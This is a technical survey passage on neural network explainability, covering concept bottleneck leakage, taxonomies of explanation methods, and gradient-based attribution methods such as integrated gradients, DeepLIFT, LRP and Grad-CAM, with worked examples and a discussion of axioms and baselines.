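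A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and the model should have done no better than guessing. It was right 69 per cent of the time. They had trained the concept part first, without the odd and even labels, so the leakage did not come from training it to predict those labels.

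The extra information was in the exact probabilities. For example, a handwritten 9 may look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its probability of being a 4 will be slightly higher, even if both probabilities are close to zero. The second part of the model can learn to use such differences. A high score for "increased tremor" could therefore help a model predict Parkinson's disease even if tremor itself were a poor guide.

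Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage persisted when they gave the model spare capacity for missing concepts or made the concept scores uncorrelated. Rounding every score to yes or no reduces leakage, but a large enough set of yes-or-no concepts can still leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds that leakage is hard to notice because it does not reduce the model's accuracy.

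One current measure of leakage, which *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. A low score can mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and another design scored 0.002, but the second predicted the label from the image without using its concepts. Leakage may still be avoidable. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested models trained on the true labels and models retrained on shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about the image or the right answer. Its own design showed no sign of leakage in these tests, while an earlier design leaked strongly.

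Designers have begun to build concepts into large language models too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The model's score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions, and its average benchmark results are within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But no list of concepts covers everything in a text, so part of the sum can come from components that nobody has named. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe adding such components as trading some fidelity for better performance. In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, the named concepts accounted for more of the output as training computation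 grew. The sum is exact even if a concept is misnamed, so researchers still have to test whether each concept matches its name.

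## Classifying explanation algorithms along three dimensions

Li and colleagues classify explanation algorithms by what the explanation shows, which models the algorithm works on, and how the algorithm relates to the model. They call these dimensions orthogonal, which implies that an algorithm's place on one should not restrict its place on the others. On the third dimension, for example, ProtoPNet's similarity scores are part of the calculation that produces its output, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation runs on an already trained network.

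### The possible answers

An explanation can show how important features are, how the model responds to found or generated examples, how it makes decisions, or how the training data affects it. Features can be inputs or quantities inside the network, such as hidden activations.

Algorithms also differ in which models they can explain. A model-agnostic algorithm uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Others need a differentiable model so that they can compute its gradient, or work only on a specific type, such as convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. These classes are nested, since a model-agnostic algorithm also works on differentiable networks.

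The relation between the algorithm and the model has four possible values:

- Closed form: the explanation follows from a formula that researchers derive directly from the model.
- Composition: the algorithm is a component of the model, and developers usually train the two together.
- Dependence: the algorithm adds new operations to a finished model, such as taking a gradient or comparing scores.
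- Proxy: the algorithm produces a second model, and people use that model to explain the first.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) alters an input many times, records the model's scores and fits a simpler model to them, usually a weighted sum with few terms. The weights show the importance of features. LIME needs only the original model's inputs and outputs, and its relation to that model is classified as proxy. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, also shows the importance of features. It adds up gradients along a line from the baseline to the input, so it needs a differentiable model, and its relation to that model is classified as dependence.

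Class activation mapping (CAM) works on convolutional networks in which the last set of filters feeds a single layer of class weights. Each filter produces an activation map showing where its pattern occurs in the image. CAM multiplies each map by the filter's weight for the class and adds the results to make a heatmap. In Li and colleagues' formula, the heatmap's values add up to the class score, so CAM only rearranges the calculation in the network's last step. This closed form exists only for this type of network.

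A counterfactual explanation is an input changed as little as possible so that the model's decision changes. Suppose the three-input network labels a photograph "horse" whenever the score is above 0.5. Starting from (1, 1, 1), the smallest set of inputs whose removal changes the label is x1 and x2, which leaves a score of 0.2. The explanation is the altered input (0, 0, 1) and the model's response to it. Some algorithms find such inputs by trial and error, while others follow the gradient and therefore need a differentiable model.

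Influence functions estimate how the error on one prediction would change if one training item counted slightly more. They use first and second derivatives of the error, so the model must be differentiable. Self-explaining models, such as neural additive models, contain their explanation as a component.

| Method | What it shows | Models it works on | Relation to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | features | any | proxy |
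| Integrated gradients | features | differentiable | dependence |
| CAM | features | some convolutional networks | closed form |
| Counterfactuals | model response | any, or differentiable | dependence |
| Influence functions | training data | differentiable | closed form or dependence |
| Self-explaining models | decision process | only themselves | composition |

### Whether the dimensions are independent

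The scheme allows 48 combinations of answers, and the nineteen families of algorithms that Li and colleagues classify fill about a third of them. Many of the other combinations may be empty because nobody has built such a method. The definitions rule out the rest. For example, researchers derive a closed form from the model's own formula, which a model-agnostic algorithm never uses, so no algorithm can be both closed-form and model-agnostic.

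Li and colleagues note that no model-agnostic algorithm has the composition relation, and suggest this gap as a direction for research. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) gives a reason to expect the gap to remain. He considers the usual dimensions mostly independent, except that only post-hoc methods can be classified by whether they are model-agnostic. If an explanation is a component of one model, it makes little sense to ask whether it works on others.

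An algorithm that treats a finished model as a black box can't be part of that model, but it can be part of a larger system that contains it. For example, a developer could put a selector in front of any black box to keep a few features, set the rest to their baseline values and pass on the result. The developer could train the selector by trial and error, using only the black box's scores. The kept features would then be an explanation that the combined system uses. This would satisfy Gao and colleagues' condition for intrinsic interpretability, that the interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output.

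The combined system, however, is a new model. Suppose the black box is the three-input network, and the selector keeps x1 and x3 for the input (1, 1, 1). The black box receives (1, 0, 1) and returns 1.2, the same score as before. "x1 and x3" correctly describes what the black box received, but the original network also received x2, and the selection doesn't show that x2 could have replaced x1. A model-agnostic composition method can therefore be used to build a new system, but not to explain an existing one.

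Li and colleagues also apply the composition label to two quite different kinds of model, those that are self-interpretable and those that write an explanation with each prediction. Gilpin and colleagues describe a system for answering questions about images that writes its explanation only after the network has decided on the answer. Editing the explanation would not change the answer, so the system would fail Gao and colleagues' condition. Li and colleagues argue that a built-in explanation is faithful if the model uses it to decide, but that argument does not cover such a system.

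Two algorithms can also relate to the model differently and still return the same explanation. When x1 + x2 is at least 1 and x3 is not negative, the three-input network computes 1 + 0.2·x3. Taking the network's gradient counts as dependence, and at (1, 1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0, 0.2). A linear model fitted to inputs from this region counts as a proxy, and its weights are also 0, 0 and 0.2.

Sarpong and Commey cite a more general result about Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average difference it makes to the score across every order in which the features could be added. The KernelSHAP algorithm calculates these values by fitting a linear proxy. If the fit includes every combination of features, the results exactly match those from averaging the differences directly. The relation may therefore describe only how an algorithm calculates an explanation, not what the explanation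 means.

### Doubtful placements

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that a person has chosen, such as stripes. An analyst collects photographs of striped objects and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector is the direction that separates them. For each image of a class, such as zebras, TCAV checks whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the class score, and it reports the share of images for which it would.

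Li and colleagues list TCAV as a proxy, perhaps because it involves training a second, simpler model. But the linear classifier predicts whether a picture shows stripes, not what the network will output, so it could not replace the network. *E-TCAV* (2026) defines the sensitivity as a derivative of the network's own class score, so "dependence" fits better. The label matters because people usually test a proxy by how closely it imitates the network, and that test would not show whether a TCAV result is right.

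Li and colleagues also wrongly state that Score-CAM, a later version of CAM, "also uses gradient information", as Grad-CAM does to weight the activation maps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed Score-CAM specifically to avoid gradients. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask, and runs the masked image through the network. The resulting class score determines the map's weight. Sarpong and Commey list Score-CAM as using forward passes only, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) treats the removal of gradients as a turning point.

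Score-CAM is still not model-agnostic, because it needs the activation maps of a convolutional layer. Grad-CAM needs them too, so the label "differentiable", which Li and colleagues allow for the CAM family, is too broad. Both methods belong under convolutional networks, with "dependence" as their relation to the model. The scheme then has no place to record that only Grad-CAM uses gradients, although this difference affects how much computation the methods need and which errors they are prone to.

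A few other entries conflict with Li and colleagues' own definitions. They list RISE with LIME as a "proxy", but RISE averages the scores of randomly masked inputs and fits no model. They also list ProtoPNet as a proxy, although its prototypes are part of the classifier itself. They describe BETA, which summarises a black box as a small number of rule sets, as model-agnostic in the text but as specific to convolutional networks in their table. Li and colleagues warn that one row may contain several algorithms that would be classified differently. It is safer to classify each algorithm separately than by family.

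Other surveys have the same problem. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or refer to taxonomies, and found that one classed TCAV as a "concept model" and another as a "meta-explanation", an explanation assembled from other explanations. One paper listed integrated gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, as perturbation-based. Another listed integrated gradients as perturbation-based and DeepLIFT as a method that uses the network's structure. Both labels for integrated gradients are defensible, because the method takes gradients at a series of altered inputs.

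### What other schemes separate

Gilpin and colleagues sort explanations by the question they answer. An explanation of processing shows why an input led to an output, like a trace of a program's steps. An explanation of representation shows what information the network contains, like a description of a program's data structures. A third class covers networks designed to produce their own explanations. Under this scheme, LIME and CAM explain processing and concept vectors explain representation, whereas Li and colleagues list all three under features.

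Gilpin and colleagues' scheme has the advantage of matching each class with suitable tests. Researchers can compare a heatmap with the effect of covering each part of the image in turn. To test concept vectors, they can train several networks on images with the class name printed on them, vary how often the name is correct, and check whether the vectors reveal which networks rely on the text. For networks that produce their own explanations, Gilpin and colleagues suggest comparing the explanations with what users expect, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

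Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, object that Gilpin and colleagues treat linear proxies and extracted rules alike, although a linear proxy is local and a set of extracted rules is usually global. Their own scheme includes scope, which ranges from local to semi-local to global. A rule that holds for a group of similar inputs, for example, is semi-local. Li and colleagues leave scope out, so they give LIME the same three labels as methods that combine many LIME explanations to explain the whole model.

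Zhang and colleagues also distinguish passive methods, which start from a trained network, from active ones, which change its design or training. They class ProtoPNet as active, which avoids wrongly calling it a proxy. They rank four types of explanation in increasing order of explanatory power: examples, attribution, the meaning of hidden units, and rules. The ranking reflects how explicit an explanation is, but an explicit rule can still be unfaithful to the network. Their "examples" category includes both prototypes and influence functions, which Li and colleagues usefully separate.

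Later authors have kept the passive and active labels but sometimes conflate them with other distinctions. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes passive methods as model-agnostic, yet its examples include CAM and Grad-CAM, which run on trained networks but not on every kind of network.

Speith proposes a combined scheme with separate dimensions for stage (whether the explanation is built in or comes after training), functioning (how the algorithm extracts information), result, scope, applicability and output format. Li and colleagues' relation dimension causes so much trouble partly because it mixes the first three. Composition concerns the stage, dependence concerns the functioning, and a proxy is a result that an algorithm can reach in several ways. Speith also allows an algorithm to fall into more than one category in a dimension, so LIME's result can be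 both a proxy and a measure of feature importance.

Speith suggests that faithfulness, which he calls fidelity, could be a further dimension, and expects methods that use a model's internals to do better on it. But using the internals doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Guided backpropagation uses them through a modified gradient calculation, yet Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which its heatmaps looked similar after researchers replaced the network's weights with random values.

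Sarpong and Commey's own scheme covers only attributions for single outputs and leaves out most counterfactuals, rules, examples and concept-based explanations. Within that area, it makes distinctions that the broader schemes miss. It sorts methods by five mathematical choices:

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | KernelSHAP |
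| Reference | What is the input compared with? | integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | What route leads from the baseline to the input? | integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, RISE |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the algorithm pass back through the layers? | layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

These choices can change an explanation even if all three of Li and colleagues' labels stay the same. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x1·x2 at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each input. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because only x2 differs from the baseline.

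The path matters in the same way. In the three-input network, x1 and x2 together account for 1.0 of the score. A path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) that raises x1 first assigns all of this to x1, and a path that raises x2 first assigns it all to x2. Either way, x3 receives 0.2 and the attributions add up to 1.2, so completeness does not determine which path is right. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct without specifying assumptions such as the path. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks as evidence that conflicts are common. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

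The five choices are the most useful scheme when two heatmaps disagree. Deciding whether to look at a heatmap or at influential training items requires one of the broader schemes.

### Newer methods for looking inside a network

Three kinds of method that became common after Li and colleagues' survey are hard to place in its classification scheme. The first is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single idea, even where individual units in the original network respond to several. The explanation consists of features, which can be internal in Li and colleagues' scheme, but a dictionary alone does not show how important any feature is for an output.

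The autoencoder is a proxy only in a limited sense, because it imitates one layer's activations and not the model's output. Gao and colleagues point out that it only approximates those activations. A dictionary could therefore look clear even though the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct still affects the output.

Circuit tracing follows an output back through a network and draws a graph of which internal parts influenced which others. Li and colleagues' scheme classifies it as showing the decision process. Some versions intervene on the original network, which the scheme calls dependence. Others first replace parts of the network with learned substitutes that are easier to read, which makes the result a proxy. The scheme gives such a proxy much the same labels as a decision tree trained to imitate the network, even though a circuit is supposed to describe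 the network's own steps and the tree may reach the same outputs by completely different ones.

Researchers can also use a language model to describe a network's hidden activations in words. The closest entry in Li and colleagues' scheme is the self-generated explanation, which the model being explained is designed to write itself. Here a separate model describes an already trained network, so the relation is probably dependence, as it is for integrated gradients. Putting both methods in the same category hides a large difference in how they can go wrong. Integrated gradients is a fixed calculation on the network once someone has chosen a baseline. A generated description also depends on what the describing model has learned, and it can be fluent but false.

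*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works, mostly on the internals of networks, and sorted methods mainly by the part of the network they explain: weights, single units, subnetworks, or a layer's representations. This puts a circuit, which is a subnetwork, in a different class from an autoencoder's dictionary, which describes a layer, but a dictionary and a written description of the same layer would be in the same class.

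The main divisions in these schemes don't separate finding information in a network from showing that the network uses it. Gao and colleagues raise the problem that probes, small classifiers trained to detect a concept in hidden activations, may detect information that the network doesn't use. Written descriptions have the same problem, since one might correctly report that a layer contains information about a fence even if later layers ignore it.

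## Feature importance from gradients and backward passes

The attribution methods that need the least computation use one forward pass through the network to compute the score and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The backward pass starts at the score and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input, so it produces a number for every pixel or word at once. Removing features one at a time would take a separate forward pass for each feature.

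### The gradient and saturation

The simplest method uses the gradient itself as the attribution:

φ_i = ∂f/∂x_i

Researchers often display the gradient's absolute value as a heatmap, called a saliency map. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) object that the absolute value hides whether a feature counts for or against the class.

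The three-input network's gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (0, 0, 0.2), because the first hidden unit stays at 0 if x1 or x2 changes slightly. The unit is saturated, meaning that x1 and x2 have already had their full effect. Smooth functions can saturate too. Sarpong and Commey's example is f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, where its gradient is only 0.034.

A gradient also ignores how much of a feature is present. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is larger for x2, which has the better return. But if the person puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of the final capital and the second for only 100. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives these amounts:

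φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

This method, called gradient × input, implicitly uses a baseline of zero. It does not correct for saturation. Every input in the worked example is 1, so the attributions are still (0, 0, 0.2), and their sum is 1.0 less than the score.

Gradient × input can also change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a ReLU unit with a bias of −10, which outputs 0 until its input x exceeds 10. Just above that point, the output is still almost 0, but gradient × input assigns slightly more than 10 to x and −10 to the bias. In their tests on DNA sequences, jumps like this gave weak matches to a pattern far too much importance.

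### Averaging over noise

Saliency maps of photographs often look speckled, because the gradient can differ sharply between nearly identical images. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradients of n copies of the input, each with different random noise ε_k:

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε_k)

The noise level is usually 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). Sarpong and Commey show that the average gradient is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose score at x is the original model's average score over the noisy copies of x. This no longer holds if the algorithm takes absolute values before averaging.

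SmoothGrad makes heatmaps less speckled but hardly helps with saturation. In the three-input network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 switches the first hidden unit on in only about one noisy copy in 5,000, so x1 and x2 receive about 0.0002 each. Stronger noise would switch it on more often but make the copies less like the original input. Even at ordinary noise levels, some copies fall outside the range of valid pixel values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error "inherent noise" and reports a proportion as high as 12.62 per cent.

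### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by also taking gradients at points where the network has not yet saturated. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in each input:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the worked example, the line runs through the points (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The first hidden unit receives 1 − 2α, so it is active for the first half of the line and off for the second. The gradients for x1 and x2 are each 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, which averages 0.5. The gradient for x3 is 0.2 throughout. The attributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which add up to 1.2. x3 is therefore the least important input according to integrated gradients, although it is the most important according to the gradient.

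As α increases, the score changes at a rate of Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)·∂f/∂x_i. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate along the whole line gives f(x) − f(x′). Each attribution is one input's share of that total, so completeness always holds.

A computer approximates the integral using gradients at a limited number of points. With five equally spaced points, α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the three-input network's attributions are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which add up to 1.0 instead of 1.2. With one point, α = 1, the method reduces to gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if necessary.

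Their method also exposed a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to the network's failure to fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They also found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question in a network that classified questions.

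Integrated gradients can still give no credit to an input that the score depends on. For example, when the score is min(x1, x2), the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), x1 receives the whole score of 1 and x2 receives nothing. This happens because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input, and so limits the score. Yet the score would be 0 if x2 were 0. Shrikumar and colleagues call this kind of result misleading. Shapley values would instead give each input 1/2, since the score requires both. Sundararajan and colleagues point out this difference and regard the choice between the two answers as somewhat subjective.

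### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it needs only one backward pass. It first runs the baseline through the network and records what every unit receives and produces. It then does the same for the input. In the backward pass, it replaces the gradient of each nonlinear unit with a multiplier:

m = (change in what the unit produces) / (change in what the unit receives)

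Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. In the three-input network, the first hidden unit receives 1 and outputs 1 at the baseline, and receives −1 and outputs 0 at the input. Its multiplier is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5, whereas its gradient at the input is 0. The weights from x1 to the unit and from the unit to the score are both −1, so x1 receives (−1)·0.5·(−1) = 0.5. The attributions for the three inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the same as with integrated gradients.

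The two methods agree here because the network is simple. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests, but not in recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, whose gates multiply one activation by another. In such networks, DeepLIFT's attributions may not add up to the change in the score. The worked example shows that DeepLIFT is not equivalent to gradient × input in general, although *Robust Explainability* (2021) states that it is.

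The Rescale rule has the same problem with min(x1, x2), so Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative influences on a unit. It measures the effect of each with and without the other and averages the two results. For min(x1, x2), each input then receives half the score.

They tested both rules on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters containing two inserted patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. One of the network's tasks was to report whether both patterns were present, so an explanation of a positive answer should mark both. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed TAL1. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where every unit receives every output of the previous layer, corrected this. The researchers knew which patterns determined the label, but could only assume that the network had learned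 to use both.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produced the horse heatmaps, divides up the whole score instead of a difference between two scores. It sets the relevance R of the output to f(x) and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit i receives a share of the relevance of every unit j that it feeds into:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

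Here z_ij is the activation of unit i multiplied by its weight into unit j, and k runs over all the units that feed into j. The shares for each unit j add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. In LRP, this property is called conservation.

Biases complicate the rule. At (1, 1, 1), the three-input network's score of 1.2 consists of a bias of 1, nothing from the first hidden unit and 0.2 from the second. If the rule leaves biases out of the denominator, as above, the second hidden unit is the only contributor, so it receives all 1.2 and passes it to x3, giving (0, 0, 1.2). The attributions sum to the score, but removing x3 would lower the score by only 0.2. At (1, 1, 0), neither hidden unit contributes anything, so the rule would have to divide 0 by 0.

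The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator so that it never reaches zero. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the denominator also includes the bias, which therefore receives a share of the relevance. The result for the three-input network is (0, 0, 0.2), and the remaining 1.0 does not reach any input. Ancona and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks, so it has the same problem with saturation. *Robust Explainability* notes that ε also absorbs a little relevance.

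FullGrad, a related method, includes the biases' contributions in its explanation. In the three-input network, the biases contribute 1 and x3 contributes 0.2, for a total of 1.2. But the biases' contribution doesn't show that x1 and x2 keep the first hidden unit off.

In practice, analysts often use different LRP rules in different layers, including the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Sarpong and Commey report that combining rules has proved more faithful than using any single rule. A heatmap labelled only "LRP" is therefore hard to interpret, because the choice of rule alone can change the result.

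### CAM and Grad-CAM

CAM stops at a network's last activation maps instead of going back to the pixels. If A_k(p) is the value of map k at position p, and w_k is that map's weight for the class, the heatmap is

M(p) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(p)

Grad-CAM replaces the weights w_k with gradients, so it also works on networks that process the maps further. For each map, it averages the gradient of the score over all Z positions, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

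α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_p ∂f/∂A_k(p)

M(p) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(p))

In a network that CAM can be applied to, the score depends on the average of each map, so the gradient at every position is w_k/Z. Grad-CAM then produces the same picture as CAM, except that its scale differs and it has no negative values.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which can lose information. Suppose a map has the value 1 on both the left and the right of an image, and raising it on the left increases the class score as fast as raising it on the right decreases it. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM leaves both places blank. A later version, HiResCAM, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position without averaging, so it marks the left as evidence for the class and the right as evidence against it.

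All these maps are coarse. The algorithms enlarge them to the size of the photograph, so the edge of a bright patch does not show exactly which pixels matter. Most versions need one forward pass and one backward pass, while Score-CAM needs a forward pass for every activation map. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) proposes a version that needs no backward pass after a one-time calibration, and reports that the method is about as faithful as established ones. The paper also points out that the usual heatmaps show where the evidence is, but not how the score would change with a feature.

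### Transformers

Attention makes it harder to pass relevance backwards because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For example, the function x1·x2 equals 1 at (1, 1), but gradient × input assigns 1 to each factor, a total of 2. In a transformer, the factors are an attention weight and the activations it multiplies, so a propagation rule that conserves relevance must specify how to divide it between them.

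Sarpong and Commey name two standard methods for transformers. Transformer relevance propagation extends LRP by passing the score back through both the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, while keeping the total the same. Attention rollout uses only the attention weights. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for information that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results across layers. Rollout takes little compute, but the doubts described earlier about attention weights apply to it.

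*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared rollout with integrated gradients on DistilBERT, a small transformer trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Integrated gradients consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Rollout often highlighted punctuation, common function words and a marker the model adds to the text. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words seemed likely to influence the prediction, which is closer to plausibility. The comparison did not include relevance propagation.

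Even the simpler methods require a lot of computation for the largest language models. Sarpong and Commey consider integrated gradients impractical at a trillion parameters, because every point on the line between the baseline and the input requires another pass through the model. An analyst also has to choose a single number to explain, such as the score of one possible next word, although the model generates many words in sequence.

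### Which properties the methods have

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that experiments cannot easily separate an attribution method's errors from the model's own odd behaviour. They therefore propose properties, called axioms, that any good method should have. Besides completeness, the main ones are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the function never depends on.
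- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

The gradient fails the sensitivity axiom in the three-input network. Only x1 changes between (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the score rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient for x1 at (2, 0, 0) is 0. Any method that satisfies completeness passes this test, because it must attribute the whole difference to the one feature that changed.

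Two functions from Sundararajan and colleagues show how a method can fail implementation invariance:

g(x) = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

h(x) = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The networks g and h always return the same value, which is 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for g and (2, −1) for h, as does LRP without the biases. LRP with the biases gives (3, −1) for both, so it passes this test, but those attributions add up to 2 instead of 1.

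| Method | Result at (1, 1, 1) | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0, 0.2) | no | no | yes | yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0, 0.2) | only for some networks | no | yes | yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | about (0, 0, 0.2) | no | no | yes | yes, if it keeps signs | n forward, n backward |
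| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | yes | yes | yes | yes | usually 20–300 of each |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | yes, unless units multiply | yes, unless units multiply | no | yes | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| LRP, biases included | (0, 0, 0.2) | not in general | no | yes, for ReLU networks | yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| LRP, biases left out | (0, 0, 1.2) | only if the baseline scores 0 | no | no | yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
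| Grad-CAM | not applicable | no | no | depends on the layer | no | 1 forward, 1 backward |

Sarpong and Commey are more generous in three entries of their own table. They list DeepLIFT as implementation-invariant under certain conditions, including use of the Rescale rule, but g and h are a counterexample for that rule. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also states that neither DeepLIFT nor LRP has the property. They credit LRP with completeness because it conserves relevance, but biases can absorb some of that relevance. They also credit Grad-CAM with linearity, although it sets negative values to zero. If two models had values of 1 and −1 at the same position, their separate maps would add up to 1 there, but the combined model's map would show 0.

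Their table is too strict in limiting the completeness of gradient × input to linear models, because the attributions also add up to the score in any ReLU network without biases.

Implementation invariance is the most debatable of these axioms. It makes sense for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input. But g and h compute the same output in different steps, and someone who wants to know about those steps could reasonably expect different explanations.

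The axioms narrow the choice of method but do not determine it. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input always satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the companion to sensitivity, which gives zero attribution to inputs the function does not depend on. They then prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, methods that average over several paths can also satisfy these axioms, as Shapley values do.

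### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by x_i − x′_i, so a feature that equals its baseline value always receives an attribution of 0. With a black baseline, black pixels have an attribution of 0, so the heatmap for a photograph of a black horse could leave out much of the coat even if the network relied on it. A white baseline would cause the same problem for a white horse.

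Changing the baseline can also reverse a ranking. With the earlier baseline of (0, 1, 0), integrated gradients gives the inputs of the three-input network scores of (0, 0, 0.2), the same as the plain gradient, so x3 is again the most important input.

Critics can fairly object that the choice of baseline makes the result arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, which found that a black baseline and an average image can give most features opposite signs for the same model and input. If an analyst can change the explanation this much without changing the model, the heatmap may reflect the analyst's choice more than the network.

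Sarpong and Commey reply that each baseline is used to answer a different question. With (0, 0, 0), the attributions explain why the score is 1.2 instead of 0, the score when every input is absent. With (0, 1, 0), they show what x1 and x3 add when x2 is already present. Both answers are correct. On this view, dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the analyst doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only right one.

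Comparing an input with a baseline works best when the data suggests a natural one. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues use the usual frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence, and advise analysts to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Photographs have no obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image because it represents the absence of objects, while Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average picture.

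A suitable baseline needs more than a score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a picture of a microscope could be slightly altered until its score for "elephant" was zero, but the attributions could then reflect the alteration. For text, they replace each word's numbers with zeros. No real word has these values, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small values, so zeros can stand for an uninformative word.

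The baseline also determines which intermediate inputs the method tests. With a black baseline, these are darkened copies of the photograph, and the network may never have trained on anything like them. Blur integrated gradients instead starts from a blurred copy and gradually sharpens it. Expected gradients averages the results over many baselines from the training data, so no single colour always receives zero credit. However, it needs many more passes, and the average may not match the specific comparison the analyst had in mind.

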